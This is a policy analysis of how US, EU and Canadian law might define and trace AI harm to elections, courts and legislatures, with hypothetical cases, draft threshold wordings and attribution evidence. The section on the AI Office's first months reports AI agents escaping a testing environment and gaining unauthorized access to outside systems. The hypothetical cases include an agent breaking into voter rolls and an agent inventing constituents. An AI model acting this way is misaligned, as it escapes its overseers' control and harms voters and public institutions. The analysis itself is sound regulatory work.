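| Test case | Must the developer assess the risk? | Is it a reportable serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Arguable: only if deceiving voters violates their fundamental rights |
| Voter-roll | Yes, as cyber offense and perhaps loss of control | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
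| Court-filings | Arguable: it is not one of the four risks, and older models do the same | Arguable: only if the delays or bad rulings violate litigants' rights |
| Constituent-letters | Probably, as harmful manipulation of legislators | Doubtful: nobody clearly loses a right |

None of these answers depends on how many people were hurt or how much the episode cost. The voter-roll case would probably have to be reported within five days, even though it falls more than $900 million short of SB 53's severity requirement.

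### Companies set their own limits on manipulation

Each signatory decides for itself how much risk of manipulation to accept. Its safety framework must describe "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger, and justify the point at which the company considers a risk unacceptable. The framework must also estimate when the company's future models will exceed the highest tier its current models have reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, so officials can at least see what limit each company has set.

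Some developers have adopted the European categories. One framework on the website of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks, alongside cyber offense, loss of control and weapons. The framework's definition of systemic risk closely follows the Act's and includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. This is much wider than SB 53's definition. After naming a risk, though, the developer still has to choose a test and a limit for it.

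The choice of test can decide whether a model passes. In the field experiment on universal basic income, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. If a company set its limit halfway between those results, the model would fail a test based on the open conversation and easily pass one based on the hidden campaign. Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different dangers. A consultancy's personas can start conversations, which the chatbot in the hidden campaign could not do, so a developer that relied only on the hidden-campaign test could badly underestimate the danger in the persuasion case.

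Testing is patchy even for dangers that are easier to define. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Companies are probably no more thorough about elections. CSIS also cites Oxford University research that found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the code. But CSIS's own comparison of laws and frameworks found that they agree on procedures, such as publishing a safety framework, far more than on which harms those procedures should cover.

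A developer could include elections in the framework it publishes for SB 53, but California holds large developers to their published frameworks, so a voluntary promise to limit election manipulation would create another way to break the law. A cautious lawyer would cover manipulation in the European document and limit the Californian one to catastrophic risk, even if the same engineers ran the same tests for both.

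### Rules for particular uses of AI

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to model developers, while other parts of the Act regulate what people build with models. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including certain uses in the justice system and in elections, and systems built for those uses must meet stricter requirements. If a software company sold courts a tool for weighing evidence, for instance, the rules would cover the tool and how it worked in court, regardless of the size of the model inside it.

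These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, and the National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as December 2, 2027. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* adds that systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. Courts and election offices are public authorities, so the requirements may apply last to some of the tools that matter most to them.

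Article 5 of the Act bans some manipulative AI practices, and enforcement of the ban began in August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. That would help in cases where an AI agent invents constituents on its own initiative and prosecutors struggle to find a guilty person. But the ban applies only when several conditions are all met, some of them highly subjective, and the forum considers the threshold high. Ordinary political persuasion, even when unpleasant, would probably not meet it.

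### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

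The office can go further than fines. After a series of incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents.

So far the office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. A Commission spokesman said the requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency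 measures*).

The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned hacking. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The answer will matter for the voter-roll case, in which an agent also breaks into someone else's system, but much less for predicting how the office would handle manipulation.

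The office is small for the work it has. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, about one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety out of 140 in the whole office. The experts who led the drafting of the code had backed a call for 100 in the safety unit alone. A developer can write a long, technical justification for its chosen limit on manipulation, and that unit needs someone who can judge whether it is sound.

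### Platforms and the Romanian election

Europe has enforced a similar duty on social media for longer. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes". The duty falls on the company that spreads the material, regardless of who or what wrote it. If the personas in the persuasion case posted on a large platform, that platform would have to deal with networks of fake accounts even if the model's developer was outside the EU's reach.

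The leading case began with Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election. The Commission ordered TikTok on December 5 to preserve data about election risks, and opened formal proceedings on December 17. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* reproduces the announcement. Investigators would examine how TikTok's recommendation system dealt with coordinated fake activity, what the company did about political advertising and paid political content, and whether it had prepared for the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

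These questions concern the company's conduct, so the Commission doesn't have to work out how many Romanians changed their votes. This avoids the hardest problem in measuring election harm, which is comparing the election with one that never took place. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Regnier told reporters in October 2026 that the Commission's aim was to make sure that the result reflected the voters' choice and that platforms did not interfere, not to decide who should have won.

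In October 2026, almost 22 months after opening proceedings against TikTok, the Commission was still collecting evidence. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but there is no legal deadline for a decision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections*. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow response "a danger to democracy". Their complaint has some merit, because a decision in 2027 would come too late to help people who voted in the 2024 elections.

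The proceedings have had some effect, although the Commission has not reached a decision. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports the Commission's account that TikTok responded with measures to better detect and label political accounts, though the Commission has an interest in saying so. The Commission has also opened proceedings against X and Meta over risks to elections and civic discourse.

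Albert (2024) observed early on, in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, that risk analysis and standard-setting under the law moved slowly, while the political response to a crisis was rushed. The Romanian court reversed its position on the election within days. The Commission has spent nearly two years on TikTok, and it is hard to believe that assessing the evidence required all of that time.

### Whether a duty without a number can be enforced

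A serious objection to the European approach is that a company can't easily tell whether its effect on civic discourse is acceptable. There is no agreed unit for measuring that effect, whereas a company can find out whether an incident killed 50 people. A careful company may spend heavily or block harmless political speech to be safe, while a less careful one may choose a generous limit and defend it at length. Regulators may also be tempted to enforce a vague rule mainly against companies they already dislike.

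*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) traces duties to manage risk back to rules on the environment, health and safety. But nobody has an instrument for measuring civic discourse like those inspectors use to measure mercury in a river.

The reply is that a financial threshold leaves out harms that nobody can price. The $85 million cost in the voter-roll case doesn't include any value for the false addresses or for the week in which eleven counties had no result. A legislature could cover that case by lowering SB 53's financial threshold to $50 million, but the case would qualify only because of what the state spent on lawyers and a second day of voting.

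Numerical thresholds don't remove vagueness either, since a court applying SB 53 would still have to decide what counts as one incident and what counts as a material contribution.

There is some evidence that regulators can enforce a duty that sets no numerical threshold for harm. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through its "For You" feed, which can show users more and more videos about sadness or body image. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes failings in how the company assessed and reduced the risk. The Commission did not need a minimum number of harmed users. But the finding is only preliminary, and it concerns mental health, where a regulator can at least draw on medical evidence about individual people.

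The duty is therefore easiest to enforce against a company that has done little. If a developer never tested its model for manipulation, or left out an obvious scenario, the AI Office can prove that from the developer's own documents. It would be much harder to act against a developer that ran a respectable test, found that its model could change the votes of 2% of the voters it talked to, and judged this acceptable because so few people discuss elections with chatbots. The office would have to show that the judgment was unreasonable, using the same incomplete research on persuasion that the developer had used. An agreed test would leave less to dispute, and American legislators who borrowed the European duty would need one too. As of early December 2026, regulators had not fined any company for harm to an election under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

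## How a threshold for institutional harm could be written

American legislators could copy the European approach and make developers assess risks to democratic processes without setting a numerical threshold. They could also keep SB 53's method, which defines a harm and bases duties on that definition, and add a definition of institutional harm. There are at least five ways to write one. The samples below are invented, and each completes a sentence that begins "An institutional harm occurs when a frontier model ..."

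- Event test: "materially contributes to the annulment, postponement or rerunning of an election, or stops a court or legislature from sitting for five working days."
- Performance test: "materially contributes to a 25% rise in a court's average waiting time or rate of corrected rulings, compared with the same months of the previous three years, or prevents 10,000 people from voting on the day set by law."
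- Conduct test: "without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be election fraud or obstruction of a public body if a human did it, whether or not anyone is hurt or loses property."
- Catch-all: "materially contributes to any other grave harm to an election, court or legislature that is comparable in severity to the deaths, injuries and losses listed in this act."
- Trust test: "materially contributes to a fall of ten percentage points, between two official surveys, in the share of adults who trust the state's elections, courts or legislature."

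| Test | Persuasion case | Voter-roll case | Court-filings case | Constituent-letters case | Innocent event it could also catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Missed, unless a court voids the result | Caught: eleven counties postpone voting | Missed: the court keeps sitting | Missed: the legislature votes on time | A model finds a real counting error, and a court orders a new vote |
| Performance | Missed: voting runs normally | Caught, if the delay affects 10,000 voters | Caught, if the usual wait is 20 months or less | Missed: nothing it measures changes | A backlog caused mainly by budget cuts |
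| Conduct | Missed: staff direct the model | Probably caught | Missed: litigants do the filing | Missed: the association directs the model | An agent helping a user request a ballot signs the form itself |
| Catch-all | Arguable | Probably caught | Arguable | Arguable | A harsh but lawful campaign that officials dislike |
| Trust | Arguable: it depends on the survey | Probably caught | Probably missed: few people notice | Missed, unless someone exposes the letters | An accurate report that a county lost ballots |

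The event test is the easiest to apply, because it depends on a decision that a court or an election official has already made. A test that mentioned only annulled and rerun elections would not cover the break-in in the voter-roll case, because the eleven counties postponed their vote rather than repeating it. The sample wording is too broad in one respect. If an auditor uses a model to discover that a county counted 3,000 ballots twice, and a court orders a new vote, the model's correct finding has contributed to a rerun. Adding "through false output or unauthorized access" would exclude the auditor's case.

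Only the performance test clearly covers the court-filings case, but it would also cover problems with ordinary causes. Suppose a court has 3,000 cases waiting and decides 1,000 a month, as many as it receives, so the wait is three months. A budget cut then reduces its output to 920 a month, while AI-drafted lawsuits add 30 new cases a month. After eight months the wait is 4.2 months, a rise of 41%. The AI-drafted lawsuits alone would have raised it by 8%, and the budget cut alone by 32%, which is already past the 25% mark. The state could still argue that AI materially contributed. A better test would compare the court with similar courts that had the same cut and fewer AI-drafted filings.

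Adding election fraud and obstruction to SB 53's list of unsupervised crimes would have limited effect. The voter-roll case already meets the conduct requirement as a cyberattack, so dropping the severity figure would help there, but adding crimes would not. In the other three cases, people direct the model, so the crimes would not count as unsupervised. Removing the human oversight condition as well would probably cover the constituent letters, but it would also make developers answer for crimes their customers planned.

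Intent is a further problem. SB 53's test is whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it, but many crimes depend on the person's state of mind, and the statute does not specify what state of mind to assume. A threshold that described the conduct itself, such as altering a voter's record without permission, would make that assumption unnecessary.

The trust test is the weakest of the five. It is difficult to separate AI's effect on trust from other causes, and two surveys of 1,000 people can differ by about four points through chance alone. The fake constituents would not lower trust until a reporter exposed them. Under this test, a losing candidate who wanted the state to investigate an AI company would also have a reason to tell supporters that the count was rigged.

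### The catch-all in SB 1047

California's legislature has already passed a catch-all, in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill's definition of "critical harm" listed three dangers: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. It then added "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". An earlier version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, referred to "comparably severe threats" instead.

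This clause probably would not have covered a damaged election. An election crisis might threaten public security in a broad sense, but courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. Every item on this list involved mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, whereas the voter-roll case cost $85 million.

A legislature could solve that problem by naming elections, courts and legislatures, as the sample wording does. It would still have to define "comparable", because there is no accepted way to decide how many false addresses on a voter roll are as bad as 50 deaths.

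CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that SB 1047's standards and definitions were "vague, overbroad and impractical". Fortune (2024) reported that opponents in general found the language too vague. These objections were to the whole bill, but they are especially strong against the catch-all because developers' duties depended on it. Before training a model, a developer would have had to plan how to test it for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed such a risk. A company can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, but to design a test for "other grave harms" it would have to guess what the attorney general will later consider grave.

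A late amendment reduced this danger. According to Brookings, it let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred. A company would then have known which event the lawsuit was about, though it might still not have known whether that event counted as a critical harm.

There is little evidence that the catch-all caused the bill to fail. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) discusses other controversies, including liability for developers, the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and the fixed computing threshold. It also describes how later bills, including SB 53, moved away from liability toward transparency. So California dropped the catch-all when it dropped the liability that had made a vague clause risky for companies.

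Vagueness would still matter in SB 53, though less. Under a catch-all, a company that had called its model safe could face a complaint under the act's ban on misleading statements about risk because of a harm it had never considered. In AGORA's copy of the act, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect most such companies.

### Canada's test for a threatened election

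Canada has more experience than most countries with a broad test of this kind. In 2019 it set up a panel of five senior civil servants to decide during federal election campaigns whether to warn the public about interference. The *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* allowed the panel to warn the public only if "an incident or an accumulation of incidents" threatened the country's ability to have a free and fair election. The panel considered how far the incidents undermined that ability, whether they could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials were in the information.

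Parts of this test would suit AI cases well. Because it counts an accumulation of incidents, officials could treat thousands of conversations with fake personas as one threat, which SB 53's single-incident requirement might not allow. Under the directive, officials also didn't have to know who was responsible, since they might be unable to find out before the vote. But the protocol left the administration of the vote to Elections Canada, the independent election agency, so the voter-roll case might have fallen outside it.

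The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, although it knew of some interference. In 2021, for example, it received a report about a story on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The story claimed that a bill from Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of Parliament, would make everyone with ties to China register as an agent of the Chinese government. The bill actually covered people who lobbied for foreign governments.

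The former civil servant Morris Rosenberg called the standard and the considerations "quite vague" in his *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*. The directive made an incident's impact on the election the ultimate question, but officials can't measure that impact during a campaign. He recommended treating actual or potential impact as one consideration among several, so that a lack of proof would not prevent a warning.

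Even people close to the panel disagreed about whether the test covered threats to a single riding (an electoral district). A member of the 2021 panel testified, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that judging such threats was not its job. But a public inquiry led by Justice Marie-Josée Hogue found that the 2019 and 2021 panels had considered the threshold at both the riding and the national level. If well-informed officials can disagree about this, an AI company would be unlikely to predict how they would apply such a test.

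The Foreign Interference Commission's *Initial Report* (2024) found that foreign interference had not changed which party formed the government in 2019 or 2021. The report called it "impossible" to determine whether interference had affected the result in a handful of ridings. It also found that interference had probably made some voters less able to cast an informed vote, "tainting the process", and said that even a small number of such voters should be a concern. A threshold that depends on a changed result would miss this damage.

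The inquiry also heard reasons for setting a high threshold. An announcement could reduce confidence in the election or look partisan, and a foreign government might deliberately provoke one. Disinformation had targeted some Conservative Party candidates, and the party told the inquiry that the panel had not played "any real and useful role". The panel had concluded in 2021 that it could not respond to a serious incident below the threshold.

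The Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report*, published in January 2025, supported keeping the panel. It recommended that the government publish the factors the panel weighs, consider letting the panel take milder steps than a public announcement, and consider adding a member from outside government.

Officials relied mainly on milder steps in the April 2025 election. According to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025), they held five weekly media briefings. In one, they attributed a WeChat operation concerning Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, to China. The panel again found that nothing had threatened a free and fair election. Nathalie Drouin, a panel member, told Parliament that the panel considered how widely a story was circulating and whether others had already corrected it, according to openparliament.ca.

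The hardest case in 2025 concerned Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest. Early in the campaign, officials gave a general briefing about foreign governments that intimidate people abroad, but did not mention Tay, partly because they feared spreading the attacks. They publicly described the online attacks on him on April 21, a week before the vote. The panel gave weight to the low engagement with the hostile posts. Engagement is a reasonable measure of how far a false story has spread, but it measures intimidation poorly, because threats can make a candidate afraid to campaign even if few other people see them.

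Canada has since replaced the protocol with the *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, under which the panel considers a range of responses, such as contacting social media platforms or the affected candidate. An announcement still has to meet a high threshold, and one factor is now whether incidents could undermine "the legitimacy of the election and trust in its outcome". The officials judge this themselves and don't have to wait for a survey.

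After three elections without an announcement, it is hard to know whether the threshold is right or almost impossible to meet. The experience of 2025 suggests that several levels of response are more useful than a single high threshold. But the panel's decisions have led to briefings, meetings with platforms and diplomatic reminders, not penalties. A test precise enough for those steps may be much too vague for fining a company.

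### Who should decide

Suppose a governor is behind in the polls, and a state agency that answers to the governor declares the challenger's AI-written messages an institutional harm. A public warning alone could change votes, and if the declaration also allowed the state to restrict the model, the challenger could lose a campaign tool in the final week.

This kind of conflict of interest already exists. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* describes how Tulsi Gabbard, as US director of national intelligence, appointed two officials to coordinate work on threats to the 2026 midterms while she was also investigating debunked claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Many voters would have had trouble trusting a warning from that office, though this doesn't show that either official acted improperly.

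Courts are the safest choice for decisions that punish a company, because they hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. But they usually act only when somebody brings a case, and a full trial could easily outlast an election campaign. If large numbers of AI-written filings may have damaged a court's work, a court elsewhere should hear the case, because the affected court would be ruling on harm to itself.

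Election bodies know more about what went wrong and can act sooner. Some are well protected from the government of the day. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian minister cited a statement by the head of Elections Canada that the post belongs to Parliament and is not part of the government. But in many American states, the chief election official is elected as a member of a party. Even a neutral office has a reason to blame an AI model for mistakes the office made. For example, a county that mailed its absentee ballots late because it hired too few people might blame machine-written records requests instead.

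An independent panel can combine several kinds of expertise, but its members may not seem independent. Hogue thought Canada's panelists were impartial, but noted that the public barely knew them and that some people would associate them with the government. The panel tried to add an eminent outsider before the 2025 election, but did not get the agreement it needed from all the parties in Parliament. The new directive provides for an outside member and consultation with the parties, though the panel can operate without an outside member. It also has the panel write its own report after each election, whereas the old protocol required an independent assessment.

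The voting rule also affects which warnings a panel issues. Canada's panel works by consensus, so a single member can block an announcement, as the National Observer pointed out when the government introduced the protocol. If each of five members had a 90% chance of supporting a justified warning, and they decided independently, all five would support it 59% of the time and at least four would support it 92% of the time. If each had a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified warning, all five would support it about once in 3,000 times, and at least four about once in 150. Real panelists influence one another, so these figures are a rough guide, but requiring unanimity prevents many justified warnings as well as nearly all unjustified ones.

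Who decides should therefore depend on how severe the consequence is. A panel with members chosen by more than one party could issue warnings and ask developers for information, perhaps by a vote of four out of five. Only a court should be able to fine a developer or restrict a model, and it should hold a hearing within a few days if an election is near. A government that wanted to abuse its power would then have to persuade people it did not appoint, though this would not stop a determined one.

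### Reporting and liability need different tests

Suppose a broad test covers 100 events in a year, and a frontier model did serious damage in 20 of them. The other 80 would lead to unnecessary reports if the test triggers reporting, or to undeserved lawsuits against developers if it triggers liability. A reporting test can therefore be broad, but a liability test must be specific enough for a company to know in advance what it must prevent.

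Proposals to widen the existing definitions don't always make this distinction. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia list seven kinds of risk to democracy, including the exclusion of communities, electoral misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their plan would eventually require automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters to be assessed using a single severity score. Committees representing different groups could order a redesign or shutdown if the score was too high.

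The list covers much more institutional harm than SB 53 does, and a developer could usefully work through it before releasing a model. Using the score to shut systems down is harder to defend. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their way of combining different groups' views may overlook strategic manipulation, and that researchers still need to test the score on documented failures. A group that wanted to stop a rival's chatbot would have a reason to exaggerate the harm it causes.

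The event test works well for assessment and reporting. Before release, a developer can work through a concrete question, such as how its model might force a county to postpone an election. After release, it can file a report once an official tells it that its model may have been involved in such an event. The test is a poor basis for liability by itself, because two judges could respond differently to the same break-in. The developer would be liable only if its case came before the judge who ordered a new vote.

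The performance test should trigger an investigation by the state, since a developer can't see a court's backlog or know about the budget cut. The catch-all could require a developer to consider dangers that nobody has listed and to answer a panel's questions about them, but it should not lead to a fine. The trust test should trigger no legal duty.

The persuasion and constituent-letters cases need a reporting rule based on conduct, without the human oversight condition. It could apply when a developer discovers that someone has used its model to pose as more than 1,000 invented people in messages to voters or public officials. That would cover the 4,000 personas and the 200,000 letters, but not a researcher who generates 5,000 imaginary voters for a simulation. The developer would have to report what it found, but would not be liable for a customer's lie.

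California could add these reporting rules to its list of critical safety incidents without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. But developers must assess only catastrophic risks in advance, so a duty to assess institutional harm would need its own definition in the act.

Liability is easiest to justify under the conduct test, when a model acts without supervision and the developer could have prevented the harm. The statute could make a developer liable if its model altered more than 1,000 voter or court records without permission and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. This minimum would exclude the agent that signed one ballot request but cover the 90,000 false addresses. A court could then order a careless developer to pay the $85 million that the voter-roll case cost the public, though the harm would meet the threshold regardless of its cost.

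## Whether the harm can be traced to a particular model

A rule that makes a developer liable for altered voter records is useful only if somebody can show whose model altered them. Attribution means showing which model produced an output and that the output caused the harm. It requires evidence on four questions, and different people usually hold different parts of that evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
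|---|---|---|
| Which model made the output? | Watermarks, signed file records, usage logs, habits of style | The developer, or only the user if the model ran on a private computer |
| Who used the model? | Account, phone and payment records, emails, testimony | The developer, phone companies, banks, the user |
| What did the output do to people or procedure? | Experiments, surveys, database change records, staff timesheets | Researchers and the institution |
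| Did the institution's failure follow? | Comparisons with similar institutions, vote margins, officials' testimony | The institution |

Suppose a plaintiff's evidence makes each of the four answers 80% likely, assuming the earlier answers are right. The chance that all four are right is 41%. American juries usually decide each part of a claim separately, so a jury could find a developer liable even though at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

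### Watermarks and signed records

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a model's output. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", afresh at each step, and the model slightly favors green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In 200 words from a writer without the key, about 100 will be green, give or take 7. The chance of such a writer producing at least 140 is less than one in ten million, so a count that high is strong evidence of the watermark and points to the company that holds the key.

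Short texts are much harder to trace. If 14 of the 20 words in a persona's post are green, the proportion is the same, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

Paraphrasing replaces some of the watermarked words, but the watermark may still be detectable. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran human and AI text through a strong paraphrasing program. The watermark was largely unaffected, but the researchers' own method, which relies on a model's internal activity, became less accurate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem for watermarking because a user who runs one privately controls the software that adds the watermark and can switch it off.

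Images, audio and video can instead carry a provenance record, a note inside the file that names the system that made it and bears the company's digital signature. Changing the file invalidates the signature, so a valid record is strong evidence of which system made the file. Little can be concluded when the record is missing, because many files never had one and a screenshot or re-recording doesn't preserve it.

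Both the EU and California now require some marking. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied to systems new to the market since August 2, 2026, and older systems had until December 2. A voluntary code explains how to comply. According to the European Commission's announcement of the code, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), deepfakes and AI text published on matters of public interest also need clear, visible labels.

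California's duties also began on August 2, but they cover only images, video and audio. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the duties apply to services with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which must add a hidden mark and offer users a visible one. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, each company must also provide a free tool that checks whether its own system made or altered a file. Related duties for large online platforms begin in January 2027.

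The European mark need only disclose that content is artificial, not which model made it. California's tools come closer to identifying the model, since an investigator could try a suspicious recording in each company's tool. But the four test cases involve text and altered records, so California's law would not require a mark on any of their outputs.

### Identifying a model by its style

Without a watermark, investigators can still look for patterns typical of a model's writing, such as words it often uses or frequent headings. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. They trained a simple classifier on some of the responses and tested whether it could identify which model wrote the rest. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

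| Text the classifier saw | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | 81% | 19% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 78% | 22% |
| Whole response paraphrased | 72% | 28% |
| Whole response paraphrased, then stripped of its opening and closing words, layout, capitals and punctuation | 56% | 44% |
| Only 50 words of that stripped text | 22% to 27% | 73% to 78% |

A language model did the paraphrasing, so these figures also give some idea of what happens when a user drafts with one model and rewrites with another. The rewritten text keeps some of the original model's patterns. But text produced with several models may contain traces of more than one, and the classifier can attribute it to only one.

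The type of task affects the classifier's accuracy even more than paraphrasing does. In a separate test on unfamiliar prompts, the classifier was right 95% of the time for arguments and advice but only 36% for rewriting, where the source text constrains the output. A letter that a model composed against the levee bill should therefore be easier to trace than a brief that a lawyer wrote and a model polished.

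Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing between two Llama models ranged from 61% to 72%, when guessing at random would get 50%. That distinction could decide whether SB 53 applies, because a company may train one model above the 10^26 threshold and a smaller related model below it. Fine-tuning, which anyone can do to an open-weight model, adds to the difficulty. Modarres and colleagues found that stronger changes made a fine-tuned model easier to distinguish from the original, but slightly different versions of the same fine-tuned Llama model were nearly indistinguishable.

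The classifier also attributes every document to one of eight models, even if the true author is a person or a ninth model. Suppose 40% of the documents in an investigation came from outside the list of eight, and the classifier correctly identifies the author of 81% of the rest. Only 49% of its answers would be correct, which is less than a civil court requires. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their method as the sole basis for decisions about individuals.

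Large campaigns are easier to trace to a model. If one model wrote 200,000 letters, an investigator could run a classifier on 500 of them, and the right model should be the most common result even if the classifier often errs on single letters. This would fail if the classifier kept mistaking that model for one particular other model, so the investigator would first need to test the classifier on letters of known origin.

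### What a developer's logs can prove

Logs of prompts and outputs can be much better evidence than writing style because they can link a particular text to an account, but they are weaker evidence of impact. When OpenAI halted the Iranian operation with the invented journalists, legitimate outlets had already published some of its stories. Their publication is evidence that editors were fooled and that readers could have seen the stories, but not of how many people read them, believed them or voted differently.

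Logs have other limits. An account may have a false name, a company may delete old records, and developers receive no logs from open-weight models run on private computers. Companies also have an interest in finding that misuse of their products had little effect, so outsiders need some way to check claims about impact.

An operator can also divide the work among providers. If the consultancy in the persuasion case split its 4,000 personas equally among four providers, each would see 1,000, and a reporting rule for "more than 1,000 invented people" would apply to none of them. Legislators could prevent this by lowering the threshold or letting companies compare suspicious accounts.

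### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented American case shows that a court may need little of this evidence. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, estimated a 99% likelihood that the recording was made with software from the startup ElevenLabs.

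Other tools gave different results. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, ran a copy of the call through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave a 2% probability that ElevenLabs had made it. Another tool rated the voice "likely human", and a university's tool gave a 69.7% likelihood that it was AI. Pindrop got 84% from the ElevenLabs classifier, perhaps with a different copy of the file. Compression can destroy the features that detectors rely on, so copies of the same recording can score differently.

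Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, settled the matter when he confessed to NBC News that he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes for $1. ElevenLabs had by then suspended the creator's account, according to a person quoted in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

Investigators used ordinary records to trace the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal telecommunications regulator, describes how they followed the calls back from a phone company, Lingo Telecom, through two calling businesses to Kramer, who was the client. Emails contained Kramer's script and instructions, and a payment app showed that his father had paid the magician $150. Investigators would have found Kramer through these records even if nobody had identified the voice tool.

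The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for 9,581 calls. It relied on a law against falsifying caller ID, because the calls displayed a number linked to a prominent New Hampshire Democrat. That offense requires intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, but doesn't depend on what the caller says. Lingo had already settled for $1 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

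In the criminal case, by contrast, a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had charged him with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, based on calls to 13 residents. Biden had not put his name on the ballot, and the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary. According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the defense argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll outside the voter suppression law, and that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate. The dispute was over what the law covered, so better proof of who made the recording would not have helped the prosecution.

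The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls. All three voters had recognized the call as fake and voted. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable anyway, because the Voting Rights Act also bans attempts to intimidate voters. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and only had to be proved more likely than not.

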